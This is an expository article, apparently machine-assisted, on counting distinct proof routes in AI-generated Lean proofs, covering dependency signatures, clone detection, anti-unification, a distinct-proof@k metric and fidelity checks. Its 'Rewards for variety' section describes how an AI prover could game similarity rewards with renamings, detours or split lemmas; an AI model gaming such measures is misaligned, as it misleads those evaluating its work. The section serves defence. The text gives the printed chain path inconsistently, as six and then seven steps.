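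Removing the traces of automation can leave a proof with almost no signature, especially when a tactic such as `nlinarith` finds the main step by itself. Two such proofs may have matching signatures even if they take different routes, so the sorter should set proofs like these aside for a person to read.

### The same lemmas applied to different objects

Lists of lemmas also don't record what each lemma is applied to. Euclid's, Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs in Nikolaou's checker all cite the two lemmas about least factors, but apply them to different numbers. The choice of number is a large part of the idea in each proof.

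The proof term contains this information, because it lists the arguments of every lemma. In the term for Euclid's proof, the lemma that a least factor is prime is applied to the product of S, plus 1. A signature can store the lemma and its argument as a single item.

Nikolaou's comparison of links works in a similar way. It gives Goldbach's proof a similarity to Euclid's of only 0.125, and Furstenberg's proof only 0.083. He notes that this separates the proofs more sharply than his other measures. But the finer version of Euclid's proof scores only 0.429, so the extra detail also makes false splits more likely.

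How a proof connects its lemmas can also matter. Suppose two proofs both use the pigeonhole principle and a lemma about remainders. One might sort a set of numbers into classes by remainder and then find two in the same class, while the other first finds two numbers that share another property and then compares their remainders. Both proofs have the same list of lemmas, but they apply the pigeonhole principle to different properties.

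A graph with an arrow from each proof step to the steps that use its result would distinguish these arguments. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) introduces a graph of this kind for Rocq, called a tactic dependence graph.

### Hidden dependence and the independence check

A proof can also depend on another route without citing it directly. In the example described earlier, Nikolaou's proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p, an approach due to Leonhard Euler, depends on Euclid's proof in Mathlib. Nikolaou says the shortest chain between them has nine steps, although the path he prints has only six.

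Mathlib's proof of that theorem depends on `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, which Mathlib proves by Euclid's method. Nikolaou reports that the shortest chain between his proof and this theorem has nine steps, but he prints only seven of the names along it.

He found the chain with an independence check. He listed by hand the Mathlib theorems that immediately imply each of his three results, then searched the closures of all nineteen proofs for them. The search produced three hits. Two were expected, because those proofs cite Mathlib's own version of the theorem directly, and the third was the Euler-style proof.

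Nikolaou calls two proofs independent if neither closure contains a library version of the theorem or the other proof's key lemmas. By this test, Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs are independent of Euclid's, but the Euler-style proof isn't. The result depends on which lemmas we consider key. If we also count the two lemmas about least factors as key, the Goldbach and Furstenberg proofs in his own checker are not independent of Euclid's.

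Dependence also doesn't show that two proofs take the same route. The chain of dependencies passes through a lemma about numbers whose prime factors all belong to some finite set. That lemma probably needs the infinitude of primes only to rule out 0. Every prime divides 0, so showing that 0 fails the condition requires a prime outside the set.

The divergence proof counts positive numbers, so a version of the lemma for positive numbers should be enough. Nikolaou also suspects the dependence is there for convenience. A sorter should report the dependence, but it isn't a good reason to put the Euler-style proof in Euclid's group.

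The check finds only the theorems on its list, so it misses any equivalent statement that nobody thought to include. This matters for AI provers, which may search the library for anything that closes the goal. Nikolaou suggests that an automated version of the check could also show whether a lemma found by an AI agent merely restates the goal.

### Comparing intermediate goals

A signature can also include a proof's intermediate statements. Euclid's proof shows that q divides the product of S, while Furstenberg's proves statements about open and closed sets. These intermediate statements differ even when the proofs depend on much the same part of the library.

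*Automatic Goal Clone Detection in Rocq* (Ghanbari, 2025) describes clone-finder, a working tool that compares statements of this kind. The tool runs each Rocq script one step at a time and records every goal with the tactics that prove it. It then makes each goal self-contained by adding "for all" in front of its free variables, so a + b = b + a in one proof and x + y = y + x in another become the same statement apart from the names. It reports matching pairs if their proofs have at least five lines.

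Ghanbari ran clone-finder on 40 projects and found matching goals in 20 of them. The average was 27.73 pairs per project, but the median was only 0.5. Two projects, Chapar and HighSchoolGeometry, account for 665 of the 1,109 pairs. Running the scripts took about half an hour per project on average, and comparing the goals took only another 45 seconds.

He then read the matching pairs and found three patterns. Some pairs have identical or nearly identical proofs. In Chapar, for instance, two theorems contain the same goal about a message in a system, and Ghanbari prints the same six-line proof for both. In other pairs, one proof covers a more general case. In the rest, the proofs are entirely different, as in two theorems from HighSchoolGeometry about where a line meets a circle.

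Ghanbari built the tool to find repeated work within a project, but a sorter could apply the same comparison to a batch of proofs of one theorem. The sorter would have to ignore the theorem itself, since every proof starts from that goal. Some pairs shared a goal but had entirely different proofs, so one shared goal isn't enough to establish a shared route. Several shared goals in the same order would be better evidence.

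Clone-finder matches goals only up to renaming, so it misses equivalent goals that list their assumptions in a different order. It can also record the wrong boundaries for a proof when one command solves several goals.

Some intermediate statements are hard to avoid, so sharing one of them is weak evidence that two proofs use the same argument. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a way to test for this by having automated provers try to prove each lemma of an existing proof again. In one version, the prover receives only the axioms and can find completely different intermediate steps. In another, it also receives all the earlier lemmas, so it is more likely to find a variant of the original proof. A third replaces parts of the lemma with variables to see whether a more general statement is provable.

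A sorter could apply the first version to a statement that two proofs share. If the prover can easily prove the theorem without that statement, both proofs using it is better evidence that they follow the same route.

### Finding a common template

Another way to compare two proofs is to look for the largest template that fits both, a technique called anti-unification. *Proof-Carrying Parameters in Certified Symbolic Execution* (2021) defines an antiunifier of two terms as a term that becomes either one when we substitute suitable values for its variables. For example, 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 both fit x + y and x + x, but x + x is the better template because it shows that the two numbers in each sum are equal.

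For ordinary terms, an algorithm by Gordon Plotkin finds the best template by comparing the two terms from the top down. It keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ. If the same pair of differing parts appears again, it uses the same variable.

We can try this on the numbers that the proofs about primes factor. In the table, lpf means the least prime factor.

| Proof | What it takes the least prime factor of | Template shared with Euclid's |
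|---|---|---|
| Euclid's | Product of S, plus 1 | The full expression |
| Mathlib's | n! + 1 | lpf(x + 1) |
| Goldbach's | 2^(2^i) + 1 | lpf(x + 1) |
| Furstenberg's | A number y from an open set | lpf(x) |

The template correctly connects Mathlib's proof with Euclid's and drops the "+ 1" for Furstenberg's. But it also matches Goldbach's proof, because Fermat numbers happen to end in "+ 1". In Euclid's and Mathlib's proofs, the 1 guarantees a new prime because the primes being considered all divide x. Goldbach's proof instead uses the fact that no two Fermat numbers share a prime factor. Only a template covering more of the proof would include this difference.

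Nikolaou proposes measuring similarity by the size of the template relative to the two proofs. He mainly wants to use this measure to find the same method in proofs of different theorems, such as infinite descent for the square root of 2 and for x⁴ + y⁴ = z². A mathematician could also read the template to understand the score and judge whether the template contains an idea or only routine steps. He hasn't yet tested the measure on his proofs.

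Proof terms make the problem harder because they contain functions and local variables. Ordinary terms always have a single best template, as *Anti-Unification Completeness Analysis in PVS* (2026) mentions when describing earlier proofs about these algorithms. Cerna and Buran (2022) showed in *One or Nothing* that some pairs of terms with functions have no best template at all when template variables may appear inside one another. A sorter can avoid this by using a restricted form of template, but it may miss some of what the proofs have in common.

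Templates based on syntax may also miss patterns that dependence graphs can find. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* compares its graph-based tool, TacMiner, with an earlier system that uses anti-unification. TacMiner learned three times as many reusable tactics from a set of Rocq projects, which made the proofs 26% shorter. This result concerns finding repeated steps, and nobody has shown that it carries over to sorting routes.

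Two proofs by the same route may also take different numbers of steps, so a template that matches them step by step won't fit both. In *Towards Automated Proof Strategy Generalisation*, Grov (2013) approached this by classifying the goals that each part of a strategy can handle. He gave an example of one strategy that fits two proofs with different numbers of tactic applications. But he described the automatic generalisation of proofs as a very hard, unsolved problem, and presented his method as a start.

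## Counting routes in a batch of AI-generated proofs

No single method can classify every pair of proofs, so counting the routes in a batch takes both automatic comparison and reading. The count also depends on the sorter's choices, especially the cut-off, so it makes sense to report a range.

### Preparing and grouping the proofs

Suppose an AI prover has written a hundred Lean files that claim to prove the formula for Gauss's sum. We first need to check that they all prove the same statement, because a prover may alter a theorem while copying it. We can write the intended statement once and offer each file's theorem as its proof:

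```
example (n : ℕ) :
    2 * (∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i) = n * (n + 1) :=
  candidate_07 n
```

Lean accepts this example only if `candidate_07` proves the intended statement, or one that matches it after unfolding definitions. The axiom list then shows whether a file relies on `sorry` or an extra axiom.

The proofs should also use the same version of Lean and Mathlib. Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *ProofBridge*, warn that Lean versions are not backward compatible. They prepared the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, for Lean 4.15.0. Burton tested his prover on the same problems with an early version of Lean 4.9.0, because the prover's developers had trained it on that version. He adds that newer versions have much stronger `simp`, `nlinarith` and `aesop` (a general search tactic). If we compared proofs from the two projects, some differences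 between their signatures would come from Lean itself.

Next we clean each proof as described earlier, by removing unused steps, unfolding the lemmas in the file and replacing each tactic's internal machinery with the tactic's name. We then extract two signatures, one from the direct premises and any inductions, and the other from the dependency closure. Many proofs may have identical signatures. If 100 proofs have only 12 distinct signatures, keeping one copy of each reduces the comparisons from 4,950 to 66. We should still record how many proofs share each signature.

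We group the proofs using both linkage rules, each with a strict and a lax cut-off, then read any pair of proofs that is grouped together in some results but not in others. Proofs whose main step is a call to `nlinarith` may have too little in their signatures to classify. If three such proofs remain unclear after reading, they could add between zero and three routes, and the reported range should allow for that.

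### An invented batch

Here is an invented example, with made-up proofs and similarities. A prover makes 20 attempts at Gauss's sum, and Lean accepts 12 of them. The accepted proofs have five different signatures:

| Signature | Proofs | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Induction, finished by `ring` |
| B | 3 | Induction with explicit rewriting |
| C | 1 | Induction to show that reversing the terms leaves the sum unchanged, then pairing |
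| D | 1 | Pairing, with a library lemma for the reversal |
| E | 1 | Binomial coefficients |

The direct premises of A and B have a similarity of 0.55. The scores are 0.48 for C and D, 0.42 for B and C, and at most 0.30 for every other pair. The number of groups then depends on the cut-off and, at the lowest one, on the linkage rule:

| Cut-off | Groups with single linkage | Groups with complete linkage |
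|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 3 |

At 0.40, single linkage joins A to B, B to C and C to D, which puts the induction and pairing proofs in one group. A person can correct this by reading the borderline proofs. A and B are the same argument, written with and without `ring`. C uses induction only to prove a fact that D takes from the library, and both then pair the terms. The batch therefore contains three routes: induction (nine proofs), pairing (two) and binomial coefficients (one). A fair report would give three routes after reading, and two to five groups at cut-offs from 0.40 to 0.60.

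### Defining distinct-proof@k

Nikolaou suggests reporting a figure called distinct-proof@k next to pass@k. A natural definition is the average number of routes in k attempts. If a prover makes n attempts and nᵢ of them are accepted proofs by route i, then

distinct-proof@k = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the sum runs over the routes. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random all miss route i. If we put all the accepted proofs in one group, the same formula gives pass@k.

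The next table shows the formula applied to the invented batch, using the three routes found by reading and the smallest and largest numbers of groups.

| k | pass@k | distinct-proof@k, 2 groups | 3 routes | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.24 | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 3.39 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With five attempts, pass@k is near its maximum, but we expect to see only 1.67 of the three routes. Uncertainty about grouping also grows with k, so a published figure should state its cut-off.

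A prover that succeeds more often tends to score higher on distinct-proof@k even if its proofs are no more varied. To compare variety alone, we can choose only from accepted proofs. In the invented batch, five accepted proofs contain 2.10 routes on average. Both calculations require the prover to continue after its first success and to save every proof.

### Evidence on variety in AI proofs

No published study appears to have classified AI-generated proofs by their dependencies at scale. Most existing evidence is about how proofs behave or how many theorems a prover solves.

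*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes a test of whether valid proofs of the same task are interchangeable. The researchers sampled several Lean proofs of each programming task from the same prover, then rechecked every valid proof on modified versions of the task. Three specialised provers each had 24 to 26 tasks with at least two valid proofs. On 54% to 71% of these tasks, depending on the prover, at least one modification broke some of the valid proofs but not others.

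So repeated samples often differ in ways that matter in practice. They don't necessarily take different routes, since a change might break one proof only because of how it names or orders its steps. On the remaining 29% to 46% of tasks, all the valid proofs survived the same changes. These proofs may be near-copies, but proofs that use different arguments could also survive the same changes.

There is little evidence on how many steps in AI proofs are redundant. Aryal's finding about intermediate claims suggests that many of OpenAI's proofs could be shorter, but not that the claims were irrelevant to the argument.

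He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied whether reinforcement learning narrows a prover's output. They trained a prover on 9,600 theorems with GRPO, a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each theorem (here 32) and training favours those that score above the group's average. They then tested it on 200 other theorems. Training greatly improved the success rate with 1 to 16 attempts per theorem, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

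To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually made the most likely proofs even more likely but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones, a pattern the researchers call rank bias.

Rare proofs matter when a prover makes many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p = 1/2, success in 512 attempts is already almost certain. If p = 1/512, the chance is 0.63, and increasing p by 20% raises it to 0.70.

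He and colleagues countered the bias by reducing the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write. During training, the original model, without updates, solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. That version also changed other training settings, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

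These results are good evidence that training can concentrate a model's output on a few likely texts, but weaker evidence that it eliminates proof routes, because an unlikely text may be a familiar argument in unusual wording. If most of the rare proofs were variants of the common ones, the model could stop producing those variants without losing any routes.

Burton's experiments have a similar limitation. He gave DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL a schedule of prompts that began the proof with different tactics. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 55 of the 244 problems, compared with 38 under ordinary sampling, so it could solve problems that ordinary sampling missed. Rewording the instructions also gave 38, and adding irrelevant comments gave 25.

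But proofs that open with different tactics may still follow the same route. Supplying opening tactics led to 12 newly solved problems, six of them with `intros`, which only names variables and assumptions.

Burton also concludes that reinforcement learning caused the lack of variety, partly because the base version of the model proved no theorems. That comparison skips the supervised fine-tuning stage. He et al. started from the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which solved the 7,707 theorems mentioned above without further training, so reinforcement learning was not the source of the ability to prove theorems. A better test would compare the number of routes in equal numbers of accepted proofs from the fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions.

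Comparing different companies' systems is harder because their proofs are often private. Tan complains that lean-eval, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, lets entrants hide their code. Researchers did print two models' proofs of the 1960 olympiad problem discussed earlier, but one proof leaves its main step to `nlinarith`, so we can learn little from the pair about whether the two models tend to choose different routes.

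### Checking a formal proof against its source

Some AI systems translate a written proof into Lean instead of searching for a proof themselves. We can then check whether the formal proof follows the written one, a property called fidelity. This is easier than sorting a batch of proofs by route, because the written proof provides a route to compare against.

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that first draws a graph of the written proof, with an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it. The system then turns each step into a separate Lean lemma, using only the premises the graph allows. In a second version, it could use all the earlier steps.

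The second version sometimes bypassed the intended argument. One problem gives an arithmetic sequence with a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11, and asks for a proof that a₅ = 17. The written proof solves 11 = 5 + 2d to find the common difference, d = 3, and then adds 4d to 5. The system proved the steps leading to d = 3 but then derived the answer from the given values and the equation a₅ = a₁ + 4d, leaving four proved steps unused.

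Listing every lemma in that file would make the formal proof look closer to the written one than it is. Removing the unused steps corrects this. A mathematician might still say that both proofs take the same route, because both use the common difference. Cabral and colleagues apply a stricter standard and count any change in a step's dependencies as unfaithful.

The test used 184 undergraduate problems. Each step receives a score from 0 to 1 for how well its Lean statement matches the written one. The score is 0 if the Lean code has errors or the step's dependencies don't match those in the written proof. ProofScore is the average over all steps, and it omits the dependency check for the two methods that don't use a graph. The table shows the results with the stronger models.

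| Method | ProofScore | Proofs with no Lean errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lemmas, graph enforced | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| Separate lemmas, graph not enforced | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Whole proof translated at once | 0.123 | 14.1% |
| One step translated at a time | 0.072 | 0.5% |

The last two methods score badly largely because their code rarely compiles, so their scores are weak evidence of which routes they would follow. The comparison between the first two is more useful but not entirely fair, because every step automatically passes the dependency check when the system enforces the graph. Enforcing the graph also seems to have a separate benefit, since the share of steps whose Lean proofs compiled rose from 68.1% to 74.2%.

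In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that ProofFlow does not check whether a step's tactics use the premises in its graph. A lemma can receive three premises and use only one. Reading the dependencies from the lemma's proof term would reveal this.

Mao and colleagues applied their system, Pistis, to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. One of these states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and reaches a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof, also valid, takes a different route by placing the triangle on its mirror image.

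Pistis uses an AI model to split Euclid's text into single claims and translate each one into Lean. After a human expert approves the translation, the model proves the claims in order and can't change them. A script also checks that any earlier proposition Euclid cites in a sentence appears in the formal proof before that sentence's claim.

This rule, as Mao and colleagues define it, shows some dependencies but doesn't require the claim to depend on the cited proposition. A proof could apply the proposition and never use the result. As with ProofFlow, a record of what each step uses would be a stronger test.

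The citation check also found two mistakes in the English translation. In the first proposition of Book III, Euclid cuts a line in half, but the translation cites Proposition 9 of Book I, which cuts an angle in half. The correct reference is Proposition 10.

Mao and colleagues asked 14 outside reviewers to compare Pistis's proofs of 30 propositions with those of LeanEuclid, an earlier formalisation of Book I. The reviewers didn't know which system had produced which proof. They rated each proof from 0 to 5 on how closely it followed Euclid's steps. Pistis averaged 4.52 and LeanEuclid 3.68. Reviewers said that Pistis represented the textbook better in 73.2% of direct comparisons.

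The language model Claude Opus 4.6 also rated the proofs of all 48 propositions in Book I on five scales, including one for whether they kept the cited dependencies. Pistis won on 26 propositions, tied on 17 and lost on five. The human ratings deserve more weight because Claude Opus 4.6 belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the Pistis proofs.

These proofs would also be useful for testing a classifier, which should put two faithful translations of one text in the same group and the proof that uses a mirror image in another.

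### What a shared route shows

When two systems prove a theorem by the same route, one may have copied the other, or they may have found the route independently or learned it from the same source. Nikolaou concludes that similarity isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but that a difference at the levels that matter is evidence of independence.

A shared route can be weak evidence of copying. In the invented batch, nine of the 12 accepted proofs use induction, two use pairing and one uses binomial coefficients. If two systems chose routes independently with these frequencies, they would agree with probability (9/12)² + (2/12)² + (1/12)², or about 0.60. Even if copying always preserved the route, agreement would be only 1.7 times as likely with copying as without it.

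A match on a rare route is stronger evidence of copying. If the first system used binomial coefficients, an independent second system would do the same only one time in 12, so a match would be 12 times as likely with copying as without it. But this assumes that the systems have nothing in common, and two provers trained on the same library could both tend to use a route that is rare elsewhere.

A recent dispute about fluid equations shows the same difficulty in research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Shortly before, Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with several AI models, had obtained a Lean-checked result for a version of the equations with an outside force. The dispute that followed was over priority and whether one effort had built on the other. According to Nikolaou, both sides trace the strategy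 to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI says that its proof is different.

Because of that earlier work, we would expect some similarity even if neither side had seen the other's proof. Dependency signatures could show where the arguments agree, but when Nikolaou wrote in November, only OpenAI's Lean files were public. The two results also concern different equations, so differences between the proofs might reflect differences between the theorems.

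Differences between proofs also have limits as evidence of independent discovery. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a language model generated a known theorem in five of 20 runs. The researchers printed one of its proofs and, because it differed from the original published proof, inferred that the model had found it independently. The difference is reasonable evidence that the model didn't recall the published proof, but it could still have learned another proof during training.

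A person or program that copies a proof can easily change its variable names, tactics and lemma boundaries, but replacing its main construction usually requires another idea. The sorter should therefore give more weight to different constructions than to a low score on direct premises.

### Rewards for variety

Developers might want to reward a prover for finding new routes, or direct several AI agents towards different ones. Nikolaou proposes a coordinator that penalises an agent when its partial proof resembles work already in progress. In either case, training or search may produce proofs that score higher without containing a new argument.

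The table lists four tricks that Nikolaou warns about, with possible defences.

| Trick | What it changes | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables | The text and the raw proof term | Use standard names |
| Adding a detour | The proof term and possibly the premises | Remove unused steps and reduce the term to normal form |
| Splitting a lemma into smaller ones | The direct premises | Unfold lemmas from the file and compare vocabulary |
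| Replacing a library lemma with an equivalent one | The direct premises and possibly the subject area | Use one name for all equivalent lemmas |

Detours are probably the hardest to prevent. If two proofs have the same 10 direct premises and one gains a detour that cites 11 other lemmas, their similarity falls to 10/21, or 0.48, below Porto's cut-off of 0.5. Removing unused steps or reducing the term to normal form may not remove those lemmas if later steps use the detour's result.

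The reward that He and colleagues introduced could have a similar weakness if used to encourage new routes. It is cut by 25% for the most likely correct proof and by smaller amounts for less likely ones. An odd wording of Euclid's proof could therefore get a higher reward than the usual wording. This wasn't a problem for He and colleagues, who wanted to solve more theorems, but it would be for a count of routes.

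Nikolaou finds that none of his measures is safe to optimise alone, and recommends treating a proof as new only if it differs at several levels. This makes cheating harder, but a single detour can still change several levels. For example, a proof could restate a fact about divisibility in terms of open sets and then translate it back, which would change its premises, vocabulary and subject area. Developers should therefore keep at least one measure out of training, and ask mathematicians to read a sample of the proofs that earn the highest rewards.

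### OpenAI's manuscripts as a test collection

Nikolaou describes OpenAI's October 2026 release as the first large collection of machine-generated research mathematics. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, counts one more manuscript than Nikolaou. About 300 of the main results have Lean formalisations. Nikolaou reports that OpenAI, in its repository, calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that they may contain errors.

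OpenAI's grouping into 373 families provides labels assigned by someone else, which Nikolaou's own test sets lack. He suggests checking these labels, and also using similarity measures to find the human work closest to each family and to decide which unformalised results people should review first.

The collection is less suitable for counting routes. Its families contain fewer than two manuscripts on average, and Lean formalisations cover less than half of the main results, so few families may have two formal proofs to compare. Manuscripts in the same family may also prove related theorems rather than the same one. Their proofs could then be highly similar because they share definitions, even if their arguments differ.

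A fair test would compare each formalised result with others in its family and with results from other families in the same area of mathematics. It should also exclude the constants that appear in the theorem statements. If proofs within a family were still more similar to each other than to proofs from other families, the families would probably reflect shared methods as well as shared topics.

Counting routes would work better with many proofs of each theorem. Nikolaou suggests collecting them from AI provers' attempts at benchmarks such as miniF2F, although he expects automation to dominate those proofs. If several developers released every accepted proof for the same 244 problems, along with the Lean version they used, researchers could compare the variety within each system and the routes that systems share.
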